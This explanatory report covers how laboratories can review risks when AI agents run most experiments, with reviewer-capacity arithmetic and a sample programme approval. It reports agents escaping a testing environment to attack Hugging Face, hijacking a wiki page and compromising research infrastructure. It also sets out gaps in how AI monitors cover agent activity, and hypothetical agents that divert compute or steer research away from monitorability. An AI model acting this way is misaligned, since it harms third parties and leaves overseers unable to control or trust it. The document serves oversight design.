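# Reviewing research risks when AI agents run most laboratory experiments

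## What changes when agents run the experiments

Research risk review means checking, before or during an experiment, whether it could cause serious harm and deciding whether it may go ahead. Laboratories have long done this in some form. A chemist writes a hazard assessment before heating an unfamiliar mixture, a university biosafety committee reads a proposal to work with a pathogen, and senior staff at an AI company decide whether a new model is safe enough to release. In each case, someone other than the designer reviews the work.

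That arrangement works poorly in laboratories that rely on AI agents, which are AI models that use tools to carry out multi-step work, such as writing code, starting jobs or operating instruments. An automated laboratory is a research organisation, computational or physical, in which agents propose and launch most of the experiments. People there are still responsible for the work, but they no longer design most of it and cannot read all of it.

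### Who reviews research, and what they take for granted

The researcher is usually the first reviewer. A manager, who controls the budget, asks whether the work is worth doing and may notice a danger. A risk or safety team reviews work in certain listed categories, and a committee handles the few cases with the highest stakes. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) says that the most consequential decisions at the leading AI companies rest with chief executives, chief scientists, the officers in charge of safety policy, and safety and security committees.

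All of this assumes that people design experiments one at a time. A researcher who needs a week to plan an experiment sends the safety team perhaps fifty a year, so the reviewers' workload grows only as fast as the research staff. The researcher can also explain the purpose of the work, and risks their career, and in a chemistry laboratory physical injury, if it goes wrong. Days pass between the plan and the launch, which gives others time to object.

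Agents plan an experiment in minutes, and the gap can vanish. *When AI builds itself*, an article by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, says that running an experiment now takes almost no human time, though it still uses computing power. It also warns that human review will become the bottleneck if people cannot check code as fast as Claude writes it.

Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that Pistillo and colleagues apply to research, shows why there is strong pressure to shorten the human steps. If those steps take a share *h* of a project's time and agents do everything else *s* times faster, the whole project goes 1/(*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*) times faster. Suppose human steps take a tenth of the time and agents speed up the rest tenfold. The project then runs about 5.3 times faster, and the unchanged human steps take up more than half of the remaining time, so further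 gains depend increasingly on shortening them. A review step that nobody minded in 2023 is now the most visible delay. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic finding that Claude sessions are idle around 80% of the time, waiting for a person.

### Two kinds of automated laboratory

One kind of laboratory is a computing cluster, a large set of linked processors on which agents train and test AI models. In April 2026 Anthropic published the results of an open-ended project that used one. People chose the question (roughly, whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one) and wrote the scoring rubric, and agents did the rest of the work.

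An experiment in such a project begins with a hypothesis, such as that the stronger model learns better if it ignores the answers its weak supervisor is least confident in. The agent writes the training code and submits a job to the cluster to train the stronger model. After the model is scored on a test, the agent shares the finding with other agents working in parallel, which consider it when choosing their next experiments.

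Anthropic's project scored methods by how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing, or some $22 an hour. The method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which seriously limits the result. Still, the important fact for a reviewer is that the agents designed every experiment themselves.

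The other kind is the self-driving laboratory, a physical laboratory in which software chooses the next experiment and robots or instruments carry it out. In a laboratory looking for a better battery material, for example, the staff set the goal, the permitted ingredients and the temperature range. The software picks a recipe, a robot weighs and mixes the powders, a furnace heats them, and an X-ray instrument measures the crystal structure of the product. The software then compares the measurement with its prediction, revises its statistical model of which recipes work, and picks another recipe. A series of such experiments, which chemists call a campaign, can run overnight with nobody in the room.

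Furnace time and chemical supplies limit the number of physical experiments, whereas a computing cluster can run thousands of jobs at once. However, an operator can stop a computing job and delete its output but cannot recover a gas that has escaped, so self-driving laboratories rely more on physical limits and emergency stops.

### How many agents, doing how much

The best figures come from AI companies, which publish them voluntarily and in different units. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026. It published that count in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes statistics that would let the public follow AI development. Pistillo and colleagues base much of their argument on it.

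According to the same source, Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. "AI leads" is AL4 on a six-level automation scale that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where it works with full autonomy. At AL4, an agent completes most of a task from start to finish after a high-level request, and people supervise, correct its course and approve what it produces. At AL3, "AI collaborates", agents do large chunks of the work under close human direction, while people make the decisions and fit the pieces together.

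More than 90% of the work at Anthropic is at AL3 or above. In August, a person still made the decisions along the way in the typical task. The step from AL3 to AL4 matters most for risk review because the agent then makes the small decisions within a task, including which experiment to run next, and the person sees mainly the request and the output.

It is easy to read too much into the 26%. The body of *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* reports that people still make the consequential decisions to go ahead or stop, while its executive summary interprets the figure as a sign that companies are increasingly handing over safety assessments and deployment decisions. The definition of AL4, which includes human approval, fits the body's account better. The average could also understate the role of agents in some areas. The paper points out that agents may lead every task in one line of research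 while people remain involved nearly everywhere else, which a company-wide percentage would not show.

OpenAI compares how long its agents run with how long its people work. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in the company's research organisation. The ratio had reached 5.7 by November, when the company published *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Before June, agents had run for less time in total than people worked.

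An agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. The September figure therefore meant 24.8 agent-hours for each human day, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* calculates, and the November figure means about 46. These hours include agents started by other agents, many of them running in parallel. They measure activity, which a reviewer has to deal with, but they don't show that agents did three or six days' worth of research. OpenAI also found that experiments per active experimenter hit a record in August, although the company had more computing power by then too.

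### How far the automation will go

OpenAI expects to automate much more research. The company announced in September that it had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By March 2028, it aims to have an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision. Pistillo and colleagues write that the leading companies expect to have no human in the loop at some point in 2027 or 2028, which goes further than OpenAI's stated goal.

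Anthropic calls full automation possible but not inevitable. It grants that more data and computing power might not produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one, in which case progress would stall until somebody had a new idea. The company thinks this unlikely because no capability it can measure has levelled off so far. Experts outside the companies are divided, according to *When AI Builds AI*, which came out of a workshop held by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

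Doubters can find support in the companies' own records. Anthropic reports that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its judgement about which goals to choose. At OpenAI, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully over six months of 2026, and high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of what the agents wrote. Anthropic does report that judgement is improving. It selected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong direction, and asked its models to suggest a better next step. Another copy of Claude, acting as judge, preferred the suggestion of Anthropic's best model of April 2026 to the human choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. Because Anthropic picked moments at which the human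 choice had room for improvement, these figures do not mean that models now judge better than people.

Success on everyday tasks is just as uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help and handle 79% of checks on training runs, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks in inference (running finished models).

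METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reached a similar conclusion in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on about 11 weeks of internal data and on staff interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, as Chan and Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. According to a summary by Globaia, METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times, and it attributes roughly 80% of the speedup to AI, mostly through help to human researchers. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

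People can set up risk review before this dispute is settled. Agents can launch enough experiments to leave reviewers short of time, whether or not they have good research judgement. Poor judgement may add to the reviewers' workload, since an agent that cannot tell a promising idea from a hopeless one has reason to try both. Agents' success in one line of research is also a poor reason to relax review in all of them, given the contrast between the 97% on Anthropic's problem and the 75% failure rate in OpenAI's inference coding.

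### The harms that review exists to catch

An experiment can produce a dangerous capability or material. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have "critical" cyber capabilities under the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous abilities in models. OpenAI then restricted Astra to research environments with higher security. Astra-class experiments had been running since at least July, so a single check before launch could not have been enough.

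In the week after the restriction, processor time for Astra-class work fell by 59.2%, but increased work on other models offset about 85% of the drop. Reviewers who stop one kind of experiment should expect others to replace it. The equivalent danger in a self-driving laboratory is that software may select a toxic or explosive compound simply because it scores well on the property the chemists asked for.

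Agents can also act outside the laboratory. Fortune (2026) reported that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents got out of a testing environment and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In response, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Another group of its agents took over a page on a German wiki, which OpenAI disclosed only after evidence emerged elsewhere. In both cases the people affected had no part in the research and no chance to object to it.

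Wasted or diverted compute, the processor time that AI research depends on, is a more ordinary harm and probably a more frequent one. Agents caused this harm at OpenAI. On July 20 the company discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the service that training ran on. Reinforcement learning dropped sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows under tighter restrictions. Agents can also limit the harm. At Anthropic, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs because of an obscure debugging setting, and an agent traced the fault in about two hours instead of the two to three days it would normally have taken. Deliberate diversion is so far mostly a hypothetical concern. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an agent that uses its compute allowance to improve its own hacking skills.

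The last harm is a corrupted result that later work relies on. Anthropic's project on weak supervisors is a mild example of how this could happen. The method that closed 97% of the gap did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, so a team that relied on that figure without further testing would have started from a mistake. When agents share findings and plan from them, as they did in Anthropic's project, an overstated result can shape dozens of further experiments before any person reads it. Each of those experiments may look harmless when reviewed alone, because the fault lies in one that finished days earlier.

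## Working out how much people can review

A laboratory setting up risk review needs to know how many experiments its agents propose in a day and how many its reviewers can carefully review. The second number, its reviewer capacity, is the number of reviewers multiplied by the hours a day each can spend reviewing, divided by the hours one review takes.

The example lab is an invented laboratory whose agents propose 2,000 experiments a day. Its six reviewers each have five hours a day for reviewing after meetings and other duties. If a review takes 15 minutes, each reviewer completes 20 a day and the team completes 120, which is 6% of the proposals. Reviewing all 2,000 at that rate would take 500 hours a day, or 100 reviewers. If the six reviewed every proposal, they would have 54 seconds for each.

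The time per review is the easiest of these figures to get wrong, and the result depends heavily on it.

| Minutes per review | Reviews a day by six people | Share of 2,000 proposals | Reviewers needed to read all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 360 | 18% | 34 |
| 15 | 120 | 6% | 100 |
| 30 | 60 | 3% | 200 |
| 60 | 30 | 1.5% | 400 |

Demand for review also grows faster than a laboratory can hire reviewers. OpenAI's ratio of agent-workdays to human workdays rose from 3.1 in September 2026 to 5.7 in November. If proposals at the example lab rose by the same proportion, the six reviewers would cover 3.3% of them instead of 6%.

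Small teams run into the same problem. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) gave groups of off-the-shelf coding agents a topic, access to the literature and computing tools, and an instruction to keep making progress. Within weeks the agents had produced research notes, paper-length drafts and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. The two researchers estimate that a full review would take them months. They found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, which makes the backlog harder to clear, because they could have quickly discarded obviously bad work.

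Checking also uses up some of the time that agents save. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a survey by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech of 637 American and British scientists. Of those whose work AI speeds up, 46% spend over a quarter of the time saved on checking the results.

### The share that safety teams read

The known figures from AI companies are far below 6%. Anthropic uses AI monitors, models that read what agents have done and flag whatever looks harmful. They flag roughly 100,000 transcripts (records of agents' sessions) a week, and people read about 50.

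Anthropic does not publish the total number of transcripts, so Pistillo and colleagues inferred it. The company says its monitors flag one or two transcripts in a thousand. At that rate, 100,000 flags a week would come from 50 to 100 million transcripts. People therefore read between one in two million and one in a million of them. The estimate rests on rounded figures and covers only Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

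The 50 cases are also preselected. According to a personal blog's summary of the company's risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a second automated stage filters out false positives and passes about 50 cases a week to researchers who specialise in AI control. If the filter works well, those are the cases most worth reading, and the tiny percentage makes the review look weaker than it is. But the filter cannot recover anything the monitors missed, and the monitors do not cover everything. According to the same summary, roughly half of agents' text reaches the monitor for both requests and responses.

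Using OpenAI's March 2026 account of how it monitors its internal coding agents, Pistillo and colleagues infer that the company sent between 0.001% and 0.01% of coding trajectories (an agent's steps through a task) for review. This share appears to be at least ten times Anthropic's, but the two figures are a poor basis for ranking the companies. OpenAI's figure covers cases sent for review, while Anthropic's covers cases that people read, and the underlying records differ. OpenAI also monitors most, but not all, of the settings in which it uses its models.

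A low share does not prove that a company is short of reviewers. At 15 minutes each, the example lab's team could read 50 transcripts in less than half a day, although a long agent session might take much longer. But reading all 100,000 of Anthropic's flags at that speed would take 25,000 hours a week, or 1,000 reviewers with 25 hours each. Anthropic has to filter its flags by machine even if it hires many more people.

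Both percentages cover only dedicated safety review. They exclude researchers checking their own agents' work, which is probably where most human checking happens. Pistillo and colleagues omit this qualification in their executive summary and state that people review less than 0.01% of all agent activity, which is too strong. For instance, OpenAI's staff had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed.

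### How closely researchers check their own agents' work

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) say in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that no leading AI company publishes figures on how well its staff understand what their agents produce. Only remarks by individuals are available. The paper quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

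Public software projects offer a partial substitute, because anyone can see who reviewed a change and what they wrote. Bodkin and colleagues studied 2,135 code repositories belonging to 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before agentic coding tools were common, with the period from October 2025 to June 2026. They measured how many comments human reviewers attached to particular lines, per 1,000 lines changed. They included only accepted changes that someone other than the author had reviewed.

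Reviewers left about four comments per 1,000 lines in early 2024. By June 2026 the rate had dropped to 36% of that level for changes with detectable AI use and to 46% for the rest. The share of changes that received any human review fell less. It stayed near 80% where the study detected no AI use and was 71% in June 2026 where it did. But for 42 accounts that submit changes in bulk, with at least 300 accepted in a single quarter, the share fell from about half in early 2024 to 20% in June 2026, though the decline was much smaller in repositories that were active throughout.

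Comments per line fell mostly because changes got larger. Based on the study's monthly counts, the average reviewed change grew from about 370 lines to about 600 without detected AI use and 770 with it, while comments per change fell only from about 1.5 to 1.1.

Several innocent explanations could account for part of the fall. The line counts include machine-generated files and copied third-party code, which few people would comment on. Cleaner code needs fewer comments, and AI reviewers, whose comments the study doesn't count, may catch some faults before a person looks. Many coding tools leave no trace, so the group without detected AI use certainly contains some AI-written code, which might be why the fall appears in both groups. The mix of projects also changed, but that matters less, because the 332 repositories active in every quarter show almost the same fall, to 36% and 52%. Bodkin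 and colleagues treat the result as suggestive of reduced attention, which is about as much as the evidence supports. Work inside AI companies may also differ from work on public projects.

Comments on code are a weak measure of scientific review. Passi and Singh's *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Biologists and computer scientists there test agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on ordinary tasks such as running an analysis, drawing a plot or updating a results file. They run the agents under fixed conditions and examine the outputs, logs and failures afterwards, rather than watching continuously.

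Closer review showed that some tasks that looked complete depended on a shortcut, misaligned data or a flawed reference. A reviewer who looked only at the final output could easily have approved them. The team had designed the tasks and was looking for faults, so a reviewer who is unfamiliar with an experiment will probably need longer. Before settling on 15 minutes, a laboratory should time some thorough reviews of its own, including tracing a result back through the logs.

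Passi and Singh call this after-the-event checking "post-hoc auditing". They compare it with real-time monitoring and with steering, which means setting an agent's task, limits and permissions before it starts, and they consider all three necessary. The three make very different demands on staff. An audit takes time only when somebody chooses to do one, whereas watching one agent through an eight-hour run would take more than the five hours a day that each reviewer at the example lab has. Steering takes time at the start, but the same instructions can then govern many experiments.

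### Whether human review is the bottleneck

Code review at Anthropic has already become the bottleneck the company warned of, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

Amdahl's law shows how the pressure on reviewers builds. If human steps once took a tenth of a project's time and agents now do everything else 100 times faster, the whole project runs 9.2 times faster. Doubling the agents' speed would raise this only to 9.6, while handing half of the human steps to agents instead would raise it to 16.8. Pistillo and colleagues conclude that the more steps a company automates, the more it loses by holding back from automating the rest.

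This argument holds only for reviews that other work has to wait for. If every experiment at the example lab needed approval before launch, the lab would run 120 a day and its agents would spend most of their time waiting. If no experiment needed approval first, the agents could run all 2,000, but people would still review only 120 of them, or 6%. Anthropic's safety staff read 50 transcripts a week, all after the work is done, so their review doesn't delay it. Review is a bottleneck when code needs approval before it can enter a shared program.

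In some laboratories, review is not the bottleneck. If the example lab's reviewers worked in a self-driving laboratory whose furnaces could process 40 samples a day, they would have 45 minutes to review each one. Furnace time would limit the research, so cutting review would not speed it up.

Where reviewers are short of time, AI can summarise the work for them. Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimated how much such summaries would have to leave out. Lermen assumes 10,000 agents that each write 1,000 tokens, or about 750 words, a second. Together they would produce about a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people reading 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would get through roughly 100 million words a day, averaged over the week. The agents' output is about 10,000 times larger, so a 300-word page would have to summarise three million words. Lermen expects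 the ratio to reach a million to one by September 2030 if computing capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year and the number of agents grows with it.

The assumed writing speed is probably too high. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a run in which about 10,000 OpenAI agents proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down under a smooth outside force. The agents produced about 130 billion tokens in 88 hours, or about 41 tokens per second each. At this speed, 10,000 agents write about 300 times as much as a thousand people can read, so each page people read would have to summarize 90,000 words, the length of a book. People still could not read everything, but a summary at that ratio is imaginable.

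Reviewers do not need to read every token, since much of what agents write is routine. At the example lab, the 54 seconds available for each proposal are enough to read about 225 words. The six reviewers could therefore read a short summary of each of the 2,000 proposals, but they would have no time left to check whether the summaries were accurate.

That is a serious weakness, because reviewers won't see what the model leaves out of its summary. Lermen points out that a reliable AI overseer is itself a goal of alignment research, the unfinished effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Anthropic uses AI summaries to prepare cases for its human reviewers, but Pistillo and colleagues report that it has not extensively evaluated that step. Summaries are useful for deciding what to read first, but they are a poor basis for approving an experiment unless somebody regularly checks a few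 of them against the full records.

People can also do more of their work before the agents start, which saves a great deal of time because one decision covers many experiments. Anthropic's project on weak supervisors relied almost entirely on this kind of early steering. With 120 decisions a day, the example lab could cover all 2,000 proposals if each decision applied to about 17 of them.

Steering is limited by what Passi and Singh call the goal-plan-execution gap. An agent has to turn a general goal into a plan and the plan into actions, and at each stage it can misread the intention or fill in a missing detail with a wrong assumption. It may also revise the plan when it meets an error. In exploratory research, a surprising result can also change the question and leave the original instructions out of date. Reviewers therefore have to use some of their time to check work already under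 way. If the example lab set aside 40 of its 120 daily reviews for this, each of the remaining 80 approvals would have to cover 25 experiments.

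## Choosing what to approve: an experiment, a research programme or an agent's permissions

If the example lab keeps 40 of its 120 daily reviews for checking work under way, each remaining approval has to cover about 25 experiments. Reviewers therefore have to approve something larger than a single experiment. They could approve a research programme, which is a set of experiments with a common question, methods and limits. They could also approve an agent's permissions, meaning the data, tools and computing power it can use without asking again. Most laboratories will need both, and will still need to approve some experiments individually, because each kind of approval lets through different failures.

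### Approving single experiments

A reviewer who approves a single experiment can see nearly everything about it, including the hypothesis, code, data, processor time and expected result. Little can change afterwards if the launch software accepts only the version of the code that the reviewer read. But agents often repair jobs that crash, and a repaired job is a new version. The reviewer probably doesn't need to review a job again if the agent only restarted it after a disk filled up, but does if the agent replaced a dataset that failed to load.

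The example lab would need 2,000 of these decisions a day. Even with enough reviewers, it could miss a risk that comes from combining several experiments that each look harmless. Suppose one experiment collects reports of software faults and another trains a small model to find similar faults. A third teaches that model to use a command line, and a fourth combines it with a model that plans well. Each experiment has an ordinary purpose, but together they could produce a model that breaks into computers. If the lab assigns reviews at random, the chance that all four go to the same one of its six reviewers is 1 in 216. Sending related experiments to the same reviewer helps, as does showing that reviewer which earlier results and models each experiment uses.

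Pistillo and colleagues describe a slower harm of this kind, in which an agent steers a company's research towards the model designs that are hardest to monitor. A reviewer could read every experiment involved and find no reason to refuse any of them.

### Approving a research programme

For a programme, the reviewer reads a plan that gives the question, the kinds of experiment, the data and the limits, and the agent writes the individual experiments later. This suits the current division of labour. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, but people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. *Human guided agentic research*, a research agenda on the forum LessWrong, gives another reason to involve people early. It argues that people who review work only afterwards cannot guide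 it, and that treating them as a bottleneck makes it easier to remove them.

Reading a plan properly takes longer than 15 minutes. If agents propose *P* experiments a day, the average programme contains *N* of them, and each approval takes *t* reviewer-hours, approvals take *Pt*/*N* reviewer-hours a day. If two reviewers at the example lab each spend an hour on every programme, *t* is 2, and reviewing programmes of 25 experiments would take 160 hours a day. The team has 30. Reviewing programmes of about 133 experiments would use all 30 hours, and reviewing programmes of 500 would use eight. The figure of 25 experiments per approval is workable only if reviewers can approve a programme as quickly as a single experiment.

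Large programmes save this time by leaving more for the agent to decide, which allows the work to drift from the approved plan. An agent might enlarge its model by 10% at each step because the last increase helped. After 25 steps the model is nearly 11 times its original size, although no step looked unusual compared with the one before. Reviewers should therefore compare each run with the approved plan, and the plan should state a maximum size instead of calling the models "small".

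Drift in purpose is harder to spot, because an agent can pursue a new question with the same models and data without exceeding any numerical limit. A mistaken approval also does more damage, because it allows 500 experiments instead of one.

### Approving an agent's permissions

Someone approving an agent's permissions reviews a list of what the agent can access rather than any experiments. This may include datasets, computing power, training runs, the tests used to evaluate models, and the ability to start other agents. Pistillo and colleagues contrast an agent that makes code run faster on AI chips with the automated AI researcher that companies hope to build. The first can affect only how efficiently models run, while the second could influence how a company trains and tests its next model. Even if the two agents were equally capable, they would need very different scrutiny.

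The number of permission decisions depends on how many roles agents have, and hardly at all on how many experiments they run. If agents at the example lab work in 40 roles, and a reviewer spends an hour on each role every 20 working days, reviewing permissions takes two hours a day. Some limits need no case-by-case review. The Kempner Institute's *Agentic AI in Research*, a guide for users of a Harvard computing cluster, states that an agent is subject to the data rules of the service it uses. Whatever the experiment, researchers may send confidential data only to a service with an agreement that covers data of that sensitivity.

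Once the permissions are set, an agent can change its question, method and code any number of times. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* distinguishes five roles for an agent's user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. Someone who approves every experiment is an approver, while someone who approves only permissions becomes an observer as soon as the agent starts work.

Permissions also tend to outlast their purpose. An agent given access to customers' conversations for a week to trace a fault may still have it six months later, when it is working on something else and nobody remembers why it was given access. Permissions should expire by default, preferably when the programme that required them ends. Reviewers should also look at agents in groups. If one agent can read confidential data, another can publish reports, and the two can exchange messages, then together they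 can publish confidential data. Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose measuring what agents can do both alone and in groups able to coordinate.

### How animal-care and biosafety committees do it

Other fields have long used something close to programme approval. In the United States, an institutional animal care and use committee approves a protocol, the written plan for a project, before the work starts, and does not meet again before each injection or blood sample. Under the federal Animal Welfare Act regulations, the researcher must state the species and approximate number of animals, the reasons for using them, the procedures, and how the project will limit pain.

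The level of review an amendment needs depends on what it changes. Under guidance from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), a researcher needs the committee's approval before changing the species or the aims of the study, making a procedure more painful or invasive, or handing the project to a different principal investigator. The committee can adopt a policy that lets staff approve some other changes, such as a switch of anaesthetic, after consulting an authorised veterinarian, but correcting a typing error doesn't require this consultation.

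Approval also expires. The US Public Health Service policy, which covers NIH-funded animal research, requires a complete new review at least every three years. Between reviews, the committee inspects the animal facilities every six months and can suspend a project that departs from its protocol.

The 2024 NIH Guidelines on recombinant and synthetic nucleic acids sort experiments by when a biosafety committee must be told about them, a distinction that is useful to a laboratory with too few reviewers. Riskier work needs the committee's approval before it begins, and the riskiest also needs approval from NIH. For some lower-risk work, the researcher notifies the committee when the work starts, and the committee reviews it afterwards. Other experiments are exempt. The Guidelines require periodic review of approved work but let the institution decide how often.

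This model fits agents poorly. A three-year approval is reasonable when surgery on each animal takes an afternoon. At 2,000 experiments a day, the example lab's agents could complete a 500-run programme in six hours if they worked on nothing else, so the reviewers would learn of a problem only after the last run. Approvals for agents therefore need limits on the number of runs and the processor time as well as an expiry date.

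Agent-run research has no close equivalent to the principal investigator. A committee knows who will do the work, checks that person's training, and treats a replacement as a significant change. A company can replace the model behind an agent overnight, and the new version may behave differently while keeping the same name and permissions. A laboratory should treat a new model version as a new investigator and name a person who is accountable for the programme.

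Amendment rules also depend on someone noticing that the work has departed from the plan. Animal researchers usually know when they are doing something new, and the veterinarians and technicians who see the animals can report researchers who don't ask permission. An agent that has misread its instructions may not recognise the departure, and often no one else is watching. However, a computing cluster's launch software can block a job that uses an unapproved dataset, whereas a committee can't physically prevent a researcher from carrying out an unapproved procedure.

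### Decisions that only people may take

Some decisions matter too much to leave to an agent under any of these approvals. A reserved decision is one that only a human may take. Pistillo and colleagues have in mind decisions whose effects would be severe or hard to reverse if they were wrong, and suggest these candidates:

- approving a costly pre-training run, the first and largest stage of training a model;
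- scaling up experiments;
- deploying a model inside or outside the company;
- weakening the oversight of agents;
- choosing a saved version of a model as the basis for further development;
- approving, delaying or pausing development or deployment on safety grounds;
- retiring or replacing a model.

One reason for such a list is that a laboratory may run thousands of experiments for each large training run it approves, so people have time to spend hours reviewing the training run. The decisions on the list also affect every later check. If an agent could approve weaker monitoring, reviewers would have less chance of catching its next mistake. Pistillo and colleagues add that harmful intentions may be harder to detect in a high-level choice than in a narrow task. Reviewers can test code for faults, but they may mistake a poor choice of research direction for a difference of opinion.

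Busy people may approve whatever the agent recommends. This is a reason to test human approvers, but it does not make an agent's approval any safer. A more practical difficulty is that work can be split into smaller runs. If only training runs above a certain size need a human decision, ten connected runs just below it may escape the rule. The laboratory should add up runs that build on one another and apply the threshold to the total.

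Pistillo and colleagues also suggest reserving decisions to shut down agents or training runs for people. This seems wise for a planned shutdown but risky in an emergency, when waiting for a person could prolong the harm. A laboratory could let monitors and automatic rules stop a run at any time, but require a person to decide whether to restart it.

Leading AI companies have not made clear which decisions they will reserve for humans however capable agents become. In a stock-market filing of November 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it was considering requiring human review and approval of "certain decisions" but, as Pistillo and colleagues point out, did not specify which. Existing lists of research tasks are little help. One by Epoch AI, a research group, includes choosing the next experiment and committing large amounts of computing power to a project, but omits safety-critical decisions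 such as relaxing the monitoring of agents. Pistillo and colleagues want companies to disclose which decisions they reserve for humans, how they ensure that approvers think for themselves, and every case in which an agent made a reserved decision.

How much oversight the remaining decisions need depends on the agent. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (October 2026), the policy research organisation RAND identifies the agent's level of autonomy as one factor. Rachel Steratore, who co-wrote the report, argues in Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) that now is the time to prepare for more advanced systems. The Kempner Institute advises its researchers to review more carefully when an agent is more capable and autonomous.

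An agent at AL4 on Anthropic's automation scale makes the small decisions within a task, so its limits need to be written down before it starts. But autonomy alone is a poor guide to risk, because an AL4 agent with a few hours of processor time and one public dataset can do less damage than an AL3 agent with access to the next model's training run. Pistillo and colleagues therefore plot autonomy against permissions and expect the most severe risks where both are high.

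### What counts as "explicit human approval"

Scientists have called for human approval of AI's work on AI since at least March 2024, when researchers from China and the West met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed that AI systems should need "explicit human approval and assistance" to replicate or upgrade themselves, or to create new systems of similar or greater ability. Other red lines covered seeking power, helping to develop weapons, carrying out serious cyberattacks and deceiving designers or regulators. The scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who received it enthusiastically, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI.

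The Beijing statement placed the burden of proof on developers. A follow-up that September, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, specified that developers must show their own countries' authorities that their systems will not cross such lines.

The Beijing statement does not define approval, so it is unclear whether one signature can cover 500 training runs. Most small experiments fall outside the rule because they do not produce a system as capable as the one running them. The rule applies most clearly to large training runs, which are already candidates for reserved decisions. "Assistance" is harder to interpret. If it means doing part of the work, people's share is shrinking, since Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code. If setting the goal counts as assistance, almost any project would meet the requirement.

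In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), Clymer, Duan and colleagues turned the red line into four recommendations for companies developing the most advanced AI:

1. Thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their systems and establish that they are safe, even as agents take over that work.
2. Have reliable tools for detecting agents that seriously misuse computing power.
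3. Quickly tell their home governments about potentially catastrophic risks that emerge from automated AI research.
4. Protect critical AI software from theft by people or AI systems, inside or outside the company.

The recommendation on understanding is the most relevant to choosing what to approve, because it suggests judging an approval by what the approver knew rather than by the number of signatures. Approving a programme can meet that standard if the plan contains the safety-critical details. Approving an agent's permissions is not enough on its own, because the approver does not know what the agent will train or how.

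### A programme approval for 500 small training runs

Suppose an agent at the example lab wants to find out whether a model learns better when it ignores the training answers most likely to be wrong. It proposes 500 fine-tuning runs, which train an existing model further on a small dataset. The reviewers approve the programme on these terms:

| Subject | What the reviewers approve | What voids the approval |
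|---|---|---|
| Scope | One question, tested on three named models of up to one billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) | A new question, a different model, or use of a trained model outside the programme |
| Data | Two listed public datasets | Any other dataset, including one that an agent has generated |
| Excluded data | Customers' conversations, personal records, material on weapons or hacking, and the questions in the final test | Any use of excluded data |
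| Permissions | Reading the two datasets, submitting jobs to one queue and writing to one folder | Internet access, starting other agents, or any control over monitoring |
| Compute | Two processor-hours a run and 1,000 in total | Exceeding either limit |
| Responsibility | One named model version as the agent and one named researcher who answers for it | A new model version or a different researcher |
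| Expiry | 500 runs or 14 days, whichever comes first | Continuing past either limit |

The excluded data includes the final test questions because a model trained on them would score well without having learned anything useful. The ban on using the trained models elsewhere addresses the harm that builds up over several experiments. If another team wants one of the models, a reviewer must review the two projects together.

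Within these terms, the agent can freely change the learning rate (how strongly each example alters the model), the order of the examples and the share of answers it ignores. The named researcher can approve a small correction, such as replacing a damaged copy of an approved dataset, and record the reason. Anything in the right-hand column puts the programme on hold, so its runs and any work that depends on them stop until a named person releases them. The agent's permissions expire when the programme ends.

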